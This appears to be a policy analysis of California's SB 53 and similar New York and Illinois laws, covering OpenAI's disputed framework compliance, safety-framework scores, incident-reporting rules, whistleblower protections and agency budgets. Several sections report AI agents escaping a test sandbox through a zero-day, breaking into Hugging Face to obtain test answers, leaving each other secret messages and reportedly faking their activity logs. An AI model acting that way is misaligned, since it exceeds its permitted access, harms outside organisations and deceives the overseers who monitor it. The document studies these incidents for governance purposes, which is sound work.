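Anthropic also kept its options open by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. In announcing it, Anthropic praised SB 53 for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". Gallagher calls the new document much thinner than the company's voluntary policy and says that it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Stelling and colleagues also judged the voluntary policy to be more comprehensive. The state can enforce only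 the document that a company publishes to comply with the statute, so a company with two documents has a reason to put its more demanding promises in the other one.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that the company had broken its own framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the case could become the law's first test.

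The dispute concerns safeguards against misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving its developer or sabotaging research. One row of a table in OpenAI's framework defines the High threshold for cybersecurity, describes the risk posed by models that reach it, and lists the safeguards they need. The safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and states no other condition.

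OpenAI rated the model High but did not claim to have met that standard. It monitored internal use only after the fact, and conceded in the system card that such monitoring could not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment.

OpenAI argued that it did not need the safeguards. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

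The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the framework, but in the column that describes the risk. OpenAI explains there that a model with both abilities might get past the barriers and monitoring that the company relies on to control every other risk. OpenAI can argue that a safeguard is unnecessary where the risk it addresses is absent. Its procedure for choosing safeguards gives this argument some support, because it begins with the plausible ways a particular deployment could cause harm.

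Another part of the framework counts against OpenAI because it lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments that could show that the company has adequately controlled the risk from a misaligned model. On a natural reading, OpenAI should have made its case about autonomy in a report on misalignment safeguards, for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. A lack of autonomy would then help satisfy the requirement rather than remove it. A further table requires a misalignment report for any model with High capability in a tracked category, but this requirement appears in the row on long-range autonomy, so both sides can cite the table.

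Outsiders had mostly read the text as the Midas Project did. In April 2025, long before anyone had a stake in the answer, the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards, qualified with "probably", among the consequences of a High cyber rating. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said after the release that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project's reading is the better one, though the "probably" in the LessWrong post shows that a careful reader had some doubt even then.

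Even if OpenAI's reading is right, someone has to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its own experts' judgement. The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI saw "improved long-horizon autonomy" in its simulated attacks, and testers at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, which is the closest of these to OpenAI's definition.

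The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. When Nolan wrote about the dispute again in July, she reported no action by the office, though a confidential inquiry remains possible.

To win a case, the state would have to persuade a court that the framework required the safeguards, although OpenAI, which wrote it, says it never meant that. The state would also have to show that OpenAI's internal use was "large-scale", a term the law gives no guidance on. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the state would have to prove as well that the model had an ability that even OpenAI could not reliably test for. OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework.

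In contract disputes, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it. SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks. If a developer's stated intention can override its framework's text, any vague clause could serve as a defence, and developers have a reason to write more of them. Reading unclear terms against the developer would reward precise drafting, but it might also lead developers to promise less. OpenAI said it would make its meaning explicit in future versions, so it could add the condition there whatever a court decided about the old wording.

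### Who decides whether a model is "Critical"

The question came up again, with more at stake, in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. They escaped from an isolated test environment through a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the defenders, and were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level.

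At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The classification may have legal force. Nolan's July article describes the framework as a voluntary commitment, while her February article treats it as binding under SB 53. The February description is correct if OpenAI uses the framework to comply with the law. Developing a Critical model without the required pause could then be a violation.

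One of the two ways a model can meet the Critical definition for cybersecurity is to find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading pointed to Critical, but he acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. A break-in at one company also doesn't show that a model could attack many critical systems.

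The other way is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. This fits the incident better, because the models worked without step-by-step direction and chose a target outside their test. But OpenAI could dispute whether the strategy was novel or Hugging Face was hardened, because neither term has an agreed measure. On the facts public in July, the experts had a serious but not conclusive case under this part of the definition.

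Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and management decides whether a model meets the Critical standard. SB 53 gives no state official the power to classify a model and sets no deadline for the developer to do so. The developer therefore decides for itself whether the condition that would require it to stop work has been met. When Nolan asked whether the models had met the Critical standard, OpenAI didn't answer directly. It promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, overseen by its board's safety committee.

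The incident also weakened OpenAI's defence from February. The company was already treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, and the models had reportedly operated on their own for days. Even on OpenAI's reading, both conditions for misalignment safeguards now appeared to be met, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI might still reply that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", but that reply would again depend on a phrase it wrote.

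### What outsiders find when they score the documents

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work for the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed what 12 companies promised in their frameworks. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results.

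| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

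The last row of the table combines the best practice that any company had adopted on each criterion. It is the most useful result for a legislator because it suggests that the typical company could triple its score by adopting practices its competitors already use. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit, which in other industries helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

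These scores do not measure compliance with SB 53. The statute requires much less than Stelling and colleagues looked for, and they assessed Anthropic's voluntary policy of May 2025, not the document it later wrote for California. They checked whether a commitment was present, so a company could score well even if it set a threshold too high to catch anything. Scoring also takes judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

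*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored model documentation using an automated system with 23 subsections, based partly on the EU's AI Act. The system gave the most weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. Assessing 50 models cost less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 percent, while most providers scored below 60 percent. The largest gap was in information on deceptive behaviour.

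xAI thus scored 80 percent for its documentation and 16 percent for its framework. A company can report plenty about a finished model without binding itself to do anything in particular about the next one. An automated check of documents also can't tell whether the tests described in them were any good.

Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions OpenAI's framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. "Guarantee" is a demanding test, since a company may do far more than its policy requires. But it is close to the right test for enforcement, because a state can punish a developer only for failing to do what its framework requires.

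Developers can write weak safety rules because SB 53 sets no minimum standard for them. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with a set of principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague agreement. It argues that those principles call for verified compliance, while SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". This is a little too harsh, because SB 53 also requires developers to carry out the intentions they disclose. Even so, ARI observes that a company could comply by writing that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. New York requires a description "in detail", which might make such an evasive framework harder to defend there, but a developer could still describe weak precautions in detail.

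### The case for trusting the developers

Defenders of the approach argue, as California legislators did, that developers know their models best and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests support them, because the company enlarged its set of simulated attacks in three system cards between August 2025 and February 2026 as its models improved.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, argued that SB 53's lack of detailed instructions was a strength for this reason, according to Gallagher. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with a dozen other contributors, makes the argument more fully. Governments that act too early may entrench bad rules, and those that wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to reduce both risks by letting companies design their own practices and requiring them to disclose the evidence,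 which legislators can use to write better rules later. On this view, the vague frameworks of 2026 are a starting point for those rules.

The argument depends on whether the government can verify developers' claims. Ziosi describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to do this. ARI counters that the law provides no systematic way to verify them, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI is more accurate about SB 53 as enacted, which requires no audit and doesn't assign any agency to repeat a developer's tests. The report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models.

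However, xAI could now face a penalty for releasing a model that exceeds its own dishonesty limit, provided that the limit is in the framework it published under SB 53. Publication also lets outsiders find problems that an agency might miss. The Midas Project built its complaint against OpenAI within five days of the release, using only two public documents.

The same case also shows that candour can hurt a developer. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that its monitoring fell short of its own standard and that it lacked a robust test of autonomy. Those admissions were useful to anyone who wanted to understand the model's risks, but they also became the best evidence against the company. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed this, and under SB 53 they can advise publishing a shorter summary.

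## What developers and employees must tell the state

A shorter public summary matters less if the state can learn the rest in private. Under SB 53, developers must send the state confidential summaries of some risk assessments and report certain incidents. Employees and members of the public can also report to the state.

### What reaches the state, and who may read it

| Channel in California | Contents | Recipient | Timing | Who may read it |
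|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Frontier AI framework and transparency reports | The public, through the developer's website | Framework changes within 30 days; transparency reports by the time of release | Anyone, except for redacted parts |
| Internal-use summaries | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Staff with a specific need to know |
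| Incident reports | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery | The office, and any state or federal body to which it passes the report |
| Public tips | The same four items | Office of Emergency Services | No deadline | The office, which may review tips but need not |
| Employee reports | A catastrophic danger or a breach of the law | Attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act | No deadline | The recipient, and any state or federal body to which the state passes the report |

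SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand more than this. If a developer reports that it lost control of a model but doesn't say for how long, the office must review the report and can call the company to ask. But the section doesn't require the company to answer, and a developer that later learns more "may" amend its report. The office also can't require a developer to hand over the unredacted version of a published document.

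New York and Illinois go slightly further by requiring each large frontier developer to name a contact person for official inquiries, though neither act expressly requires that person to answer them. New York's office can also add reporting duties by rule, a power that Morrison Foerster describes as broad, so it can require more information if it finds the reports too thin. California officials would have to wait for the legislature to add such duties.

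The internal-use summaries could be the most valuable of these documents, because developers usually have stronger models than the ones they have released. A transparency report covers a model only when the developer releases it, so the summary may be the only official notice of a model that the company keeps for itself. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose assessments of internal models publicly, but amendments replaced that requirement with confidential summaries, according to a September 2025 committee analysis by the California State Assembly.

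However, a developer must summarize only "any assessment" it has made. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that such a duty can reward a company for assessing less, or less rigorously, unless the law sets a minimum. SB 53 partly remedies this by requiring a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and then to do what it described, although the developer writes that description itself.

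The developer also has some control over the timing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that leads to the state's reporting portal, quotes the rule that a developer may specify another "reasonable schedule" in writing. In New York, the office must agree to any such schedule. Illinois' text is less clear, because the agency's agreement might apply to the schedule or only to later updates.

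Secrecy can protect the public, since a detailed account of an unreleased model's weaknesses would interest thieves and foreign governments, but it also limits what the state can do with the information. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports and employee reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't list the internal-use summaries, and neither does Illinois' law. New York's office may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the published text of that part of the RAISE Act. Arnold and Llerena consider New York's approach more sensible in substance. They argue that states often lack the expertise to judge a threat to national security, so a warning about one is of little use if it stays in a state office.

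California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and a company could argue that it had not discovered an incident until it finished investigating. New York and Illinois leave less room for this argument because their 72-hour deadline starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If a company reached that point on 20 July and treated it as the date of discovery, its report would be due on 23 July in New York or Illinois and on 4 August in California.

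The 24-hour warning of imminent death or serious injury goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, and not necessarily the agency that collects the other reports.

If a developer follows an equivalent federal standard instead, California might receive no reports from it. New York would require copies of the federal reports at the same time federal officials receive them.

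The public will see very little of this, because all three states exempt the reports from their public records laws. The agencies must publish yearly summaries that combine the incidents and remove the names, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because so few companies train frontier models, officials may have to leave out a good deal to keep a company anonymous.

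### What counts as a critical safety incident

A developer has to report an incident only if it falls into one of four categories:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
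4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A developer would therefore not have to report that a thief had copied the weights of the world's most capable model, or that a model had escaped onto the internet and stayed there, unless someone was hurt. Deception is the only incident it must report before any harm has occurred.

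In late amendments, the legislature chose to limit some categories of reportable incidents to those that "actually result in harm", according to the State Assembly's analysis. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, later said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the reporting thresholds when the law passed, according to Mission Local.

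New York and Illinois use the same four categories. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds property damage to the category on model weights, but this seems to come from an earlier draft. The New York and Illinois texts mention only death and bodily injury in that category, and Arnold and Llerena, writing for the same institute, treat the three states' definitions as identical.

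### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The company had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks for the test, but nobody had told the agents to leave their isolated environment or attack Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. No one was injured, and the known financial damage was limited.

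Arnold and Llerena went through the four categories that month and concluded that OpenAI "arguably" had no duty to report. The category on model weights doesn't apply because nobody was hurt, and the one on catastrophic harm doesn't apply because the damage was far below 50 serious injuries or $1 billion. OpenAI did lose control of its models in the ordinary sense, but that is reportable only if it results in death or injury.

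That leaves deception, which has three parts, and a developer must report only if the incident meets all of them.

The first part is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. They bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating. But they may have just been using every means available to solve a problem, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. Better evidence came in late August, when METR published an independent investigation. According to Mission Local, METR said the agents had left one another secret messages. They had also reportedly faked parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to describe as anything but deception.

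The second part of the definition concerns the test. SB 53 excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking in a closed environment. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets this part of the definition.

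They consider the last part the hardest to meet, because the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes a disaster somewhat more likely, and a break-in that does little damage falls far short of mass injury. A good reply is that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. Although the damage was small, whether it counts as an incident depends on what the behavior shows about future risk. OpenAI's own technical report, quoted by CyberScoop (2026), called the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". The argument for a duty to report was stronger by the end of August than in July, though a court could still have decided either way.

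At a legislative hearing on 10 August, about two weeks before METR's report, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the law, and a duty to report every intrusion could make the important cases harder to spot among routine ones. But an attack on an outside company by a group of AI agents acting on its own initiative isn't routine, and a law on frontier AI safety might be expected to cover it.

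The public learned of the attack from the companies. Hugging Face detected the break-in, stopped it, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified the agents as its own. In August it published its technical report and let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate.

OpenAI set the limits of that investigation. It gave the researchers access to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. But according to CyberScoop, agents had begun leaving notes for each other in mid-May and had reached the internet by 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed and prohibited internet access that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged new activity, but the test continued. The researchers also agreed not to examine the two questions an enforcer would ask first: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether the company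 had acted properly on what it knew. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation.

A report to the state probably would not have answered those questions. The form requires a date, a reason and a "short and plain statement", and OpenAI's voluntary posts contained far more than that. Arnold and Llerena write that the state would need to know, among other things, how secure the test environment was, how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

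They also object that the law makes a developer decide whether its model practiced deception, and whether the deception shows greater risk, before it has to tell anyone. Officials need the report to work out those same things. If the developer decides that the incident doesn't qualify, the office receives no report to review. Anyone else may submit a tip, and Hugging Face could have done so in July. But a victim can describe only what happened on its own computers, and Hugging Face didn't know at first that a frontier developer was involved.

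As a remedy, Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. They think the state can use broad categories because the reports are so short, and that it could require longer reports only in serious cases. Companies could send a brief notice during an emergency and the details afterwards.

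### Would New York or Illinois have required a report?

Neither the RAISE Act nor Illinois SB 315 was in force in July 2026. Even if they had been, it would have been just as doubtful whether OpenAI had a duty to report, because they define a critical safety incident in the same way. The 72-hour deadline would have mattered only if OpenAI had that duty.

New York could change this more easily than the other two states, because its office could use its rulemaking power to require reports of escapes that hurt nobody, without another vote by the legislature. It could also ask for more detail than the statute lists. No one has tested how far the office can go beyond the act's definition, and a developer might challenge an ambitious rule in court.

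California's abandoned bill, SB 1047, might also have done better. Scott Wiener, who wrote it, told Mission Local that it would have covered the incident because it could have been triggered in several ways. But he had an interest in being proved right, and nobody can test the claim now.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their systems had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. SB 53 did not require reports of those incidents, or of one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The hijacking became public only when Reuters reported it in September. KQED noted that other developers' silence doesn't prove they have had no similar incidents. Because the law requires so few reports, the state can't tell whether a silent company has had no incidents or has chosen not to disclose them.

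### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the company as the first major AI laboratory to do so. In a LinkedIn post, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

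The proposed definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it may be too narrow. It would not clearly cover agents that escaped onto the internet without attacking anyone. The passage quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* also asks for monitoring but does not mention a duty to report the findings to the state, so a developer could detect an escape and still keep it private.

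People were suspicious of OpenAI's proposal because the company had fought SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who heads a company specializing in AI control systems, as saying that the proposal could create a "moat" around established developers, since smaller companies would have to pay for the same monitoring, staff and internal committees. OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young ones often could not.

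Whether the suspicion is justified, and how far, depends on who the new duty would apply to. If it applied only to large frontier developers, it would fall on Google and Anthropic, which can afford it. If it applied to everyone who trains a frontier model, it would be a much heavier burden for a start-up. OpenAI also had a simpler commercial reason to ask for the duty. It said its new safeguards had come at "great cost" and had delayed its research, so a common rule would place similar burdens on its rivals. That would help OpenAI, but it would also reduce the pressure on every developer to skimp on safety. Kimura himself accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they gave the company an advantage.

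Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, found OpenAI's claim to have supported the law "a little funny". He still welcomed the request, because policymakers often find it strange that a model could be dangerous before its release, and it helps them to hear about that danger from the company that built such a model.

The proposal came in the last days of California's legislative session, and it did not become law. The shorter reporting deadline in Newsom's later plan would not have helped by itself in July, because the Office of Emergency Services had concluded there was nothing to report.

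### Employees who can speak up

If a developer isn't required to report something, or chooses not to, the state may learn of it only from an employee. California protects employees in two ways.

Under the state's general whistleblower law, any employee can report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or to a superior who has the power to address it, and the employer may not retaliate. The Institute for Law & AI explains that SB 53 made this older protection more useful by giving developers new legal duties, so employees can now report breaches of those duties too. If a framework promises four weeks of testing and the company stops after four days, any employee with reasonable cause to believe this can report it to the attorney general. The same applies to a misleading safety claim or an unreported critical safety incident.

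SB 53 also protects employees who warn about dangers that break no law, but only if they are "covered employees", whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. That could include everyone who works on information security, since they help to prevent the theft of model weights, or only a few members of the safety team. The Institute thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide, so employees have to guess whether they are covered before they speak.

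The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, so the law's high threshold for a catastrophe applies. The Institute observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough. A model that threatened hundreds of people through separate accidents would not qualify either, nor would one that might carry out a huge cyberattack because a human told it to.

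Suppose an OpenAI employee had wanted to warn the state in late June 2026, when the monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity. The employee might have reasonably feared that the agents would break into another company, as they soon did. But the employee would have had much more trouble showing reasonable cause to believe in a danger as large as the law requires. Alleging that OpenAI was breaching its framework would have been safer, but the employee would have had to interpret the same unclear document that lawyers and watchdogs were already disputing.

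Contractors have neither kind of protection. The bill once covered them, according to an earlier California State Assembly committee analysis, but the legislature removed them in September 2025. This is a serious omission because developers often hire contractors to attack their models and look for weaknesses. Outside evaluation companies also lack protection from retaliation, though they may be the first to see a dangerous result and they depend on the developer for access and future work. A contractor can still use the public portal but risks losing the contract. The Institute suggests that a contractor who has worked full time for a single developer for years might persuade a court to treat the arrangement as employment.

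SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a responsible person inside the company. It doesn't list the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' own incident reports. Nor does it expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency, so the eight people who told the Financial Times about OpenAI's shortened tests would have had no clear protection under it.

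Covered employees at large frontier developers can also use the anonymous internal channel. The company must tell its directors about complaints every quarter, so a manager can't hide one from them. But the law doesn't forbid the company from trying to identify who complained, which may be easy if only a few people can use the channel. Employees need only good faith to use it, but they need reasonable cause, a higher standard, to claim protection from retaliation. An honest worker with a weak case could therefore follow the procedure, be identified, and have no remedy if the company retaliates.

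### How good are the protections?

In December 2025 a critical investigation of these provisions by the San Francisco Public Press found that amendments between 2 and 5 September had replaced dozens of lines in the bill and narrowed who could report and what they could report. It compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads, which protect contractors as well as employees and cover any safety hazard. It also showed that other industries had for years protected reports about practices that break no law, which Wiener had called "a very bold new step".

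SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns of a future catastrophe, and the employee needs only a reasonable belief, even if the prediction proves wrong. The newspaper therefore overstates its case when its comparison table marks the law as offering no protection before harm occurs. It is also probably wrong to treat a clause on falling share prices as a limit on what a whistleblower can recover in court. New York's act contains a similar clause but no whistleblower rules, so the clause is more likely meant to stop a fall in a company's share price from counting towards the $1 billion of damage.

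Its main criticism still holds, however. The group of people with special protection is small, and the danger they must identify is extreme. The fine for retaliation is also low. The Institute puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. An employee who sues has better prospects, because a court can award damages and order the employer to stop retaliating, and SB 53 shifts the burden of proof in the employee's favor.

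Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the narrower wording. He told the Public Press that if too many people could claim protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, and that the companies also worried about their trade secrets. But SB 53 protects reports to officials and superiors, not leaks to newspapers, and covered employees' reports to the state are exempt from the public records law. Trade secrets would therefore be reasonably safe even if contractors could report too.

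A better defense is that the people who manage these risks are most likely to understand them, so their warnings will be better informed. That may justify giving them a special channel, but it isn't a reason to deny protection to an outside tester who finds the same danger. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) still counts the secure channel and the duty to post employees' rights in the workplace as steps forward. The Institute similarly calls the provisions a partial success, mainly because employees can now report many more kinds of breach.

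Illinois largely copied California's rules but improved them in one respect. According to the enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly, a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger to the emergency management agency as well as to the attorney general, so the agency that reads the developer's account can also receive the employee's. The act also leaves in place the state's general Whistleblower Act, which employees outside the safety team can use to report breaches.

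New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, but the state's general law already protects workers who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute notes that the danger can be to a single person, and it describes California's general law as narrower because it excludes contractors. A contract tester may therefore be better protected in New York than in California, although New York does not require an anonymous internal reporting channel.

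A report may lead to nothing even if the law protects the employee who made it. The Institute points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a developer has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. Suppose a covered employee convinces the attorney general that a new model could help someone release a deadly virus, but the developer has fully followed its framework. The state could alert the federal government or the legislature, but SB 53 would give it no way to stop the release.

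## The staff, money and expertise of the enforcing agencies

A developer's quarterly summary may conclude that an unreleased model poses little danger. That conclusion is useful to a state only if some official has the knowledge and time to question it. Such officials are part of a state's enforcement capacity, meaning the legal powers, staff, money, expertise and access to information that let an agency detect and prove a breach.

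### Posts and budgets

The best figures come from California, where the governor asks the legislature for money to carry out each new law. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the requests for the Office of Emergency Services and the Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs. A later agenda from the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2026) adds a request for the Department of Technology. New York and Illinois have no public figures for this work.

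| Body | Usual work | Main tasks under the frontier AI law | Posts and money for those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Disasters, the 911 telephone system, homeland security; 1,914 positions | Receive incident reports and internal-use summaries; publish a yearly summary of incidents | 2 positions and $618,000 a year |
| California Department of Justice | The state's lawsuits and criminal investigations; 6,093 positions | Sue over breaches; publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports | 8 positions; $2.2 million in the first year, then $2.1 million a year |
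| California Department of Technology | The state's computer systems | Recommend new definitions; assess the risks of frontier models to the state | 1 position, and $360,000 once for temporary help |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Banks and insurers | Register developers, review reports, write rules, charge fees | No public figure |
| New York attorney general | The state's lawsuits | Sue over breaches | No public figure |
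| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Disasters, homeland security, nuclear safety | Receive incident reports, internal-use summaries and, from 2028, audit reports | No public figure |
| Illinois attorney general | The state's lawsuits | Receive incident and audit reports; sue over breaches | No public figure |

California's requests are for eleven positions and about $3.2 million in the first year, not counting the technology manager's salary. A company at the law's revenue threshold takes in that much in less than two and a half days.

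These figures show what the governor thought the law needed at the start of 2026, and the final budget may differ. In March, the Senate subcommittee's staff recommended that members leave the first two requests open, and in April they recommended approving the third. The governor revised his budget in May, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the California Assembly Budget Committee's *Hearing Agenda* (2026), he then asked for 11 permanent positions to run a new regional emergency center and $14.3 million for antitrust cases, but nothing more to carry out SB 53.

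The $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services is meant to set up channels for developers and the public to submit reports. The request includes nothing about evaluating those reports. In the same list, the governor asked for slightly more, three positions and $668,000, to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations. The pet planners have to deal with local governments all over California, while only a few companies train frontier models, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the AI work is underfunded. If five large developers each send a summary every three months, the office will receive 20 a year, which two people have time to read closely.

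Even so, the governor asked for less than the low end of what legislative analysts had expected the work to cost. The California Legislature's *SB 53 Senate Third Reading* (2025), written shortly before the final vote, estimated that the office's costs could be "in the low millions of dollars annually", depending on how many staff it needed to receive the summaries, review incident reports and write its yearly report.

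The office has struggled with complicated technology before. When it first asked for money for a new digital 911 system, in the 2018–19 budget, it expected to finish by 2022 and spend $132 million over five years, plus $40 million a year to run the system. By March 2026 it had spent $456.6 million and expected to finish in 2030. The pandemic caused part of the delay. Dispatch centers that tried the new system reported lost and misrouted calls, and the Senate subcommittee's staff wrote that the office's earlier updates "did not mention or understated significant challenges". Reading risk summaries is a far smaller job than rebuilding a telephone network, but in both the office has to rely on companies that understand the technology better than it does.

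Three trade groups (CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association) warned legislators that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the confidential summaries, and that the office would need "ironclad safeguards". A collection of risk summaries from every large developer would be worth stealing. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* shows that the office put the reporting portal on the web page of its cyber defense unit, which is a sensible place for it. Because they defend computer networks, the unit's staff can probably follow an account of how an AI agent broke into one, but they are less likely to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

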